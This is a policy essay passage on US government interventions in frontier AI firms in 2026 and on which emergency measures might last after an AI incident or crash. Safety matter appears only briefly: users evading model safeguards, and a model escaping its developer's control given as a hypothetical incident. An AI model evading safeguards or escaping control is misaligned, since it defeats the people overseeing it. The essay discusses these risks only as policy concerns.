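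The directive covered only foreigners, but American export law made it very difficult to suspend access for them alone. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many people reach the models through other companies' software. If a bank in Chicago builds Fable into a research tool, Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account and can't tell that one of the analysts is Canadian.

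The government's stated reason was that hostile users might get around the models' safeguards and endanger national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter that weekend.

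### The legal basis for the directive

The letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the department's export regulations, written to keep goods from foreign military intelligence, lets it notify a company that particular exports need a licence.

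Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has often sent them privately to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal journal. The letters are quick to issue because they avoid the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, said the letters do not need their formal approval, S&P Global reports.

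Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the department's use of export controls on a particular frontier model as unprecedented, and no earlier case is known. It is legally unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Unlike a chip shipped to Shanghai, Fable stays on the provider's servers when somebody there asks it a question, and only the answer is sent abroad. Export experts quoted in the Miami Herald doubted the department's authority because export rules do not control remote access. The Harvard Law Review treats the question as unsettled. The government's best reply is probably that an answer can contain controlled technology, such as instructions for breaking into a network. But that would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners.

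Members of Congress also questioned the step. In an 18 June letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, they called it a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole AI industry (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The government retreated in two stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised at the same time to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic was preparing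 to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its main product. The company may therefore have made these promises as much to avoid another letter as to respond to the first. Because the company complied and the department withdrew the controls, the legal question remained open.

### GPT-5.6 and the review framework

The government restricted the next model without using any legal power. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 and offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted 12 days, compared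 with 18 for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product customers were already using.

The executive order had set a deadline of 1 August for the review framework. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. It is also unclear whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. That matters because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the framework prevents such sharing, foreign regulators will depend on American findings that they cannot check.

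The government's later steps included a voluntary accord on 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force. Companies could leave the accord without breaking the law, so it gave the government no new power to compel them.

### What ended and what stayed

| Measure | Legal power | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel Anthropic, February | Defense Production Act | Never carried out |
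| Ban across federal agencies and contractors, February | None specified | Blocked by the California court |
| Supply chain designation, March | Section 3252 | Struck down in August |
| Supply chain designation, March | 2018 procurement security act | Upheld in September; rehearing requested |
| Executive Order 14409, June | President's general authority | In force |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable and Mythos, June | Export-control law | Lifted after 18 days |
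| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | None | Ended after 12 days |
| Review framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | Finished but unpublished in mid-October |

The restrictions on particular models ended quickly, but the arrangements that grew out of them outlasted them. Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release, and Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government. Officials had now shown they were willing to stop or undo a release if they disliked the result. The Commerce Department also kept the powers cited in its letter, so it could send another letter without asking Congress.

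### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, the liberal think tank's vice president for technology policy, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in all but name. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat government requests as orders.

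Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. He worries mainly about secrecy. He suggests that under unpublished rules, officials could accept one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or delay one company's model while approving its competitor's.

The administration bases its position on the text of its order, which describes the policy as working collaboratively with industry and rules out mandatory licensing. No law penalises a developer for declining the review. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing. The June directive did not strictly contradict the order, because section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under a separate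 law.

For 18 days, though, licensing was in force for two models, because foreigners could not use them unless the department granted a licence. The two companies' experiences also support Conner. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and the company ended up under a legal order. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and got approval within two weeks. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and officials may have been more worried about Fable, but a developer would have little reason to think it safe to refuse the next request.

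"Licensing" may be too generous a term for this arrangement. Companies that wanted to build nuclear reactors after 1954 needed a licence, but they could read the rules, apply for a decision and challenge it in court. An AI developer under the 2026 framework has no public rules to consult and may never receive a formal decision that it could appeal. The informal approach lets officials act within hours and change their methods as models improve, but it leaves companies with less protection than an openly mandatory system would.

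### Bills in Congress

Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to write the rules. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Several bills deal with parts of the problem.

| Bill | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Early attempts at federal rules for frontier models and emergency restrictions | Introduced by August 2026 |
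| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Compulsory evaluation of certain models before release | Introduced as H.R. 6356 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft in July 2026 |
| House bill renewing the Defense Production Act | Priority orders only in declared emergencies or disasters | Approved by committee in April 2026 |

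None of these had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Defense Production Act bill had advanced furthest, but it would restrain the government less than it seems to. It requires a declared emergency, and the one declared after the attacks of September 2001 is still in force, so a president might not need to declare another. The bill also deals with the one power that Hegseth threatened to use but did not, while the government acted against Anthropic through procurement and export law.

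## Which emergency measures would last in AI

The earlier episodes suggest a forecast for AI, but each step of the argument behind it is only partly right, and the exceptions change the forecast. The argument is that governments in an emergency use powers they already hold, and that their measures last if they do well on the persistence checklist, meaning they have a staff, organised beneficiaries, no expiry date and a cost that few people notice. It also assumes that AI resembles railways, banks and airlines closely enough to follow the same course. If all of this were true, officials would respond to a major AI incident with tools like those they used on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and some of those tools would become permanent.

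### Old powers first, new laws later

President Wilson took over the railways under a clause in an army spending law, and the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models under existing export rules. Officials who must act the same day have little choice but to use powers they already have.

After the first weeks of an emergency, though, existing powers matter less because Congress can pass new laws quickly. It passed the TARP law in two weeks and created the TSA in two months. Existing powers may also suit a new technology poorly. LawAI, a research institute, criticizes powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and the lack of due process for the company they affected. It wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

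Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the White House has resisted regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Another thinks Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. A disaster would probably change more votes than the election did, as the September 11 attacks changed votes on airport screening.

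### Laws that last but stop working

The checklist accounts for the survival of the TSA but not for the defeat of the railway unions in 1920. It also doesn't address the possibility that an AI rule will stay in force after it no longer fits the technology. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost under $2 million in ten years, so the law will reach far smaller companies than Congress had in mind. Better training methods may also give models below the threshold abilities that once required more computation.

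Congress can avoid this by letting an agency decide which models count. Under the executive order of June 2026, the head of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests. Such a rule stays up to date, but companies cannot predict which models it will cover, and outsiders cannot check the decisions.

### How far AI resembles the earlier industries

AI companies were growing fast when the government intervened in 2026, so the world wars are a better guide to that intervention than the bank bailouts. Officials dropped most production controls soon after both wars, but in 1950 Congress revived the power to issue orders and has mostly kept it since. If a financial collapse left some AI firms needing help, the bailouts would be the better comparison.

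A model is also easier to copy than a railway. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough computers can run. Some developers publish their weights, and the US government cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It cannot control foreign developers either. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* puts the American lead over Chinese laboratories at about seven months in early 2026. Strict controls on American releases might therefore delay a dangerous ability by only months.

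This is a good argument against relying on such controls, but it does not show they would be short-lived. The TSA has outlasted some very poor test results. Controls on data centres would probably work better than controls on models, because data centres are large, stay in one place and need a lot of electricity.

The government is also a major customer of the industry it wants to control. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models while the Commerce Department wanted tighter ones. A government's purchasing can undermine its own regulation, as the Railroad Administration's did in the 1919 dispute over steel prices. But government orders can also create companies that depend on them, as they did in aerospace after 1945.

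The most serious objection is about people. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, imagines step by step how the government would force a company to cooperate.

1. The government obtains an existing model without the company's restrictions. Within about three months, better models are on sale elsewhere.
2. It demands the newest model. The company hands it over, but the model refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it.
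3. It compels the company to retrain the model. Work slows, and a few senior researchers who object to the change resign.
4. Investors worry about political interference and become reluctant to put in more money, so the company struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered.
5. The government guarantees those contracts and takes board seats in return. By then it controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

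The scenario is invented, but parts of it are plausible, because researchers in California can change employers freely and many are already rich. It depends on the government leaving rivals alone, since researchers would have fewer places to go if the same rules applied to every American laboratory. Laboratories also use AI for a growing part of their own research, which may make them less dependent on a few people.

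These differences make it more likely that the state will control AI companies without owning them. Some writers on AI policy call this "soft nationalization". They expect that as the government's security worries grow, it will add one control after another, such as permanent liaison officers, limits on customers, approval for large training runs and board seats. Full ownership would be a last resort, partly because several leading laboratories belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. However, the term is loose. If it covers every inspection and reporting rule, it already applies to most regulated industries.

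### Seven measures and two kinds of incident

In a safety or security failure, an AI model causes serious harm or nearly does, for instance by helping criminals shut down a power grid or by escaping its developer's control. In a financial collapse, investors stop funding AI and the companies that borrowed to build it cannot repay their debts.

All the ratings in the table are inferences from the earlier episodes. "Used" means the American government adopts the measure, or makes it compulsory, within a year of the incident. "Lasts" means the measure, if used, is still in place ten years later.

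| Measure | Safety failure: used? | Lasts? | Financial collapse: used? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Likely | Likely, but less strict | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Resident evaluators | Likely | Likely if a law requires them | Possible, as a condition of aid | Unlikely |
| Incident reporting | Very likely | Very likely | Possible, for hidden debts | Likely |
| Production orders | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
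| Public shareholding | Unlikely | Likely | Likely if the crash spreads | Likely |
| State insurance | Possible | Very likely | Likely for lenders if the crash spreads | Likely, as an expectation |
| Outright takeover | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible for one firm | Uncertain |

### After a safety or security failure

Requiring government approval before a model's release would be an obvious step, because the government already examines models that developers submit voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. No politician would want to abolish such a review and then face another incident. But delays cost a few rich companies a lot of money, and Coffee's account of bank rules suggests that these companies would gradually get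 the review relaxed. A 90-day review might shrink to 30 days, with exemptions for models similar to earlier ones, while the office that runs it stays open.

Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away, while Anthropic could presumably end an arrangement it entered by choice. After a serious incident, Congress would probably make resident evaluators compulsory. They would be more likely to last if the companies paid for them through a fee, because an agency that depends on yearly votes in Congress is easier to defund.

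Incident reporting is the measure most likely to last, because it costs little and threatens nobody's product. California has required reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require them within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not act on what they knew.

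Production orders would make sense if defenders needed computing power quickly. Suppose a cloud company has rented out all of its 100,000 AI chips when a wave of cyberattacks begins. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could give 10,000 of them to a federal agency for six weeks, and the customers who lost them could not claim damages. The order would end with the attacks, but the Act would remain, as it has after every earlier use, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

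If a large AI incident led private insurers to exclude harm by AI from their policies, hospitals and banks that use AI would probably ask for a state insurance programme like the US one for terrorism, which Congress keeps renewing. A scheme for AI developers could follow the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear reactor operators share the cost of one another's accidents. State insurance would be one of the hardest measures to end, because businesses throughout the economy would benefit from it and it would appear to cost nothing until the next incident.

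The government would have less reason to take shares in AI companies, because a regulator can forbid a risky release that a shareholder can only vote against. Officials would also have little to bargain with, since a healthy company wouldn't need the government's money.

A takeover would become likely only if a company could not secure a dangerous model or refused to. The president would probably need a new law, because the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. How long the state kept the company would depend on whether the danger passed. The state returned the railways after the war that had justified running them, but it kept control of nuclear weapons because they remained dangerous.

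### After a financial collapse

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, describes two possible collapses. In a sectoral bust, most of the damage stays within the technology industry, as it did after the dot-com boom. That boom had produced between 7,000 and 10,000 internet start-ups, of which 4,800 had disappeared by mid-2003. In an economy-wide crash, losses spread to banks, insurers and pension funds, as they did in 2008.

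The sums involved make the wider crash a serious possibility. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025. By the end of November 2026 it was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), so the industry was closing the gap, but it remained large.

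The way companies finance this spending could spread a loss quickly. The chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its stake would lose value. Some of the debt does not appear in the companies' own accounts. Meta, for example, arranged for a separate legal entity to borrow for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Lenders in this market include funds that manage pensions and life insurance.

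This does not make an AI developer too big to fail in the way a large bank is. A bank can collapse over a weekend if its depositors all want their money at once. A developer has no depositors, and a bankruptcy court could keep its computers running while it looked for a buyer. One reason for a rescue would be that the developer's lenders could respond to their losses by no longer lending to anybody. Another would be that hospitals or government agencies could not work without the developer's model, and the number of such users is likely to grow.

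The government could rescue lenders more easily than developers. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes have had to be open to at least five solvent firms, and jhallard counts only three or four companies that can build the most advanced models. A programme for frontier developers alone might fail that test, but one that bought corporate debt in general would pass. The Defense Production Act allows loans and guarantees for essential industries, but its fund can carry over only $750 million from year to year. That is small next to the roughly $700 billion that, by Ramzanali's figures, five large technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

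Several groups want politicians to rule out a rescue in advance. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the watchdog Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry in all circumstances. Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reported the appeal as Nvidia's shares were falling. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges lawmakers to prepare now to resist the companies' demands. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout.

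No-bailout promises may shape the terms of a rescue, but they are unlikely to prevent one in an economy-wide crash. Creditors still expect the government to rescue large banks, although Congress banned rescues of single firms in 2010. A more convincing policy would make failure less harmful. For example, it could require AI developers to plan how customers would keep their service in a bankruptcy, much as large banks must write living wills.

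Ramzanali also opposes bailouts, but says any relief for firms should come with public benefits such as shares. Relief in exchange for shares is the most likely route to public ownership. Both the TARP law and the airline payroll law provided for warrants, and officials have since taken shares in companies that were not failing. Without an obligation to sell, the government could keep a stake in a recovering developer for decades, as it has with Fannie Mae.

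Ramzanali also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would provide government-owned computing for researchers and public bodies. Creditors of bankrupt owners would sell the data centres cheaply. After 1945 the government did roughly the opposite, moving its aluminium plants into private hands, but it had willing buyers then. It might have few in an AI crash, so the data centres could stay public for as long as the synthetic rubber plants did. The government kept those for a decade, and the data centres' chips would be out of date well before then.

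The other measures have weaker prospects in a financial collapse. Companies that had lost their customers would have spare computing power, so nobody would need a priority order to get it. Release reviews might loosen, because officials trying to revive the industry would be reluctant to delay its products. Evaluators could enter as a condition of aid, but such conditions have usually ended when the firm repaid the money. New reporting rules for hidden debts would probably last, though, because they would become part of company accounting laws that have no expiry date.

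Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that help for the industry has already begun, through a bill full of favours to AI companies. Easier permits are not a rescue, because the industry is growing and nobody is failing. But the critics are right to look at permits, which need no yearly vote on money and so are more likely than a loan to become permanent.

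### What lasting measures would bring

Officials in a permanent body who had examined ten generations of models would be better placed to recognise a dangerous ability than a group assembled after an incident. They might also notice it months before the public could use the model, because developers test their systems long before release. Early warning gives governments more choices, including milder ones, whereas regulators in 2008 had only a weekend to find a buyer for Wachovia.

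The same body could do harm in several ways.

- Established companies would have experience of the process and staff to handle it, which a newcomer would lack.
- Secret tests would let officials favour one company over another, as Conner fears.
- Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may soften their reports.
- A developer that expected the state to pay for a disaster would have less reason to prevent one. Suppose the state covered all damage above $1 billion, and each year brought a 1-in-500 chance of an incident costing $51 billion. The state would be giving the developer free insurance worth about $100 million a year.

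The last problem is the easiest to reduce. The state could charge for the cover and raise the price for developers with poor safety records, or make all developers share the cost, as nuclear operators do. Secrecy is harder to reduce, because publishing a test for hacking ability may help people who want to hack. Officials could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the reasons for each refusal, and withhold only the test questions.

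### The case for lasting public control

Senator Bernie Sanders has the most detailed plan for public ownership. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares in a public fund. The members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. A 5 percent annual payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

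The main argument for the plan is that no private owner should make decisions on this scale alone. Sanders adds that developers trained their models on the work of millions of people, who therefore deserve a share of the returns. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Congress accepted similar reasoning about nuclear technology in 1946. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes more generally and say critics overlook their civic benefits.

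The idea of public shares in AI companies has support outside the left. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he favoured public shares, but not as much as 50 percent. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for backing government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

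AI companies may have their own reasons to welcome state intervention. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, thinks a government with a large stake in the companies would have a reason to make sure they never failed.

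Kimball's objection is strong, and the yearly payment makes it stronger. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, and the Treasury would indeed not have paid for the shares. But if share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $500 a person. Voters would notice, and Congress would come under pressure to support the companies.

Ownership could also weaken safety rules. If the state held half of a company worth $500 billion, a delay that cut the company's value by 2 percent would cost the public fund $5 billion. The commission would have to choose between safety and the payment it was supposed to protect. Sanders answers that the commission would be independent and serve the public interest. Even so, the people receiving payments would be a much larger lobby than the people worried about a particular model.

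The fund would do better on the checklist than any other proposal here. Every American would gain from keeping it, and the payment would be easy to see, while shareholders would bear the cost. Although the fund would be very hard to pass, it would also be very hard to repeal.

### The case for limits written into law

Others accept that the state needs emergency powers over AI but want Congress to define them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, known as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, takes this approach. LawAI reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would also override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model helped motivate her.

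Amodei published a fuller plan on 30 November 2026. It has five parts, which Stanton describes in detail.

- Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Testing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
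- Resident evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- A speed limit. A much more capable model could not immediately help to build its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
- Pacing. A law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

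Under the 90-day version, a company that finished a model on 1 March could not use it for research on the next one until 30 May. Anthropic already waits 14 days by choice.

Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process". Under his plan, officials would have had to follow a known procedure before sending the June export-control letter. But a procedure that takes weeks could be too slow for a model that is already causing harm. Congress could address this by allowing a short emergency ban that expires unless the government justifies it in court.

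Amodei argues that compulsion is needed because one careless company can endanger everybody, however well the others behave. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that waits 90 days gives its rivals that time to gain on it. Because compulsion would not bind Chinese developers, he also wants strict controls on chip exports and on China's access to American data centres. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits that developers could exceed only after proving their safeguards. Yet by early December the companies had only the voluntary White House accord of September.

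If Congress adopted all five parts, some would probably last longer than others. Incident disclosure and testing would gain staff and routines, which would help them last. The speed limit would be the most vulnerable, because it would constrain the companies every time they built a model, while the public would never see the accidents it prevented. Under Coffee's theory, the companies would lobby against it as soon as attention faded, even though some of them now ask for it.

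### The fear of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, says Amodei's plan is an example. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the makers of the many small, specialised models businesses use could not.

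Sacks has a point if the rules apply to everyone, because compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half of its revenue. Post-crisis bank rules may have deterred newcomers in the same way.

Amodei's proposals cover frontier models, which would exempt most small companies at first. Sacks's better objection is that the exemption would not last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that a draft bill he attributes to Anthropic, which would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold would catch more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Congress could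 let the threshold rise or define the frontier by a model's abilities, so his objection is a reason to change the bill rather than to have none.

Some AI safety advocates make the opposite criticism. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove the safeguards. A rule cannot satisfy both criticisms, because exempting small models protects new companies but does nothing about those dangers, while covering small models would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

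Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) makes a broader case against public control or ownership. He says every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central management in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Some of those calls were mistaken, but that does not mean they all were, and few people would now abolish the safety testing of aircraft. The economic regulation of airlines is better evidence for his argument, since new airlines appeared once it ended in 1978.

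The history of aviation therefore suggests that Congress should separate safety tests from decisions about who may compete. Keeping them apart would be hard in AI, because a developer can lose its lead after a delay of even a few weeks. Informal agreements do not prevent capture either. In June 2026 officials negotiated privately with companies, and those on good terms with the administration had an advantage that no published rule would have given them.

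An expiry date could limit capture by forcing Congress to review both the threshold and the results. But Kysar's objection to temporary laws applies strongly to AI, because the industry is rich enough to lobby at every renewal. A shorter list of permanent powers, with a right to challenge each decision in court, might protect small companies better than a broad law that Congress reopens every few years.
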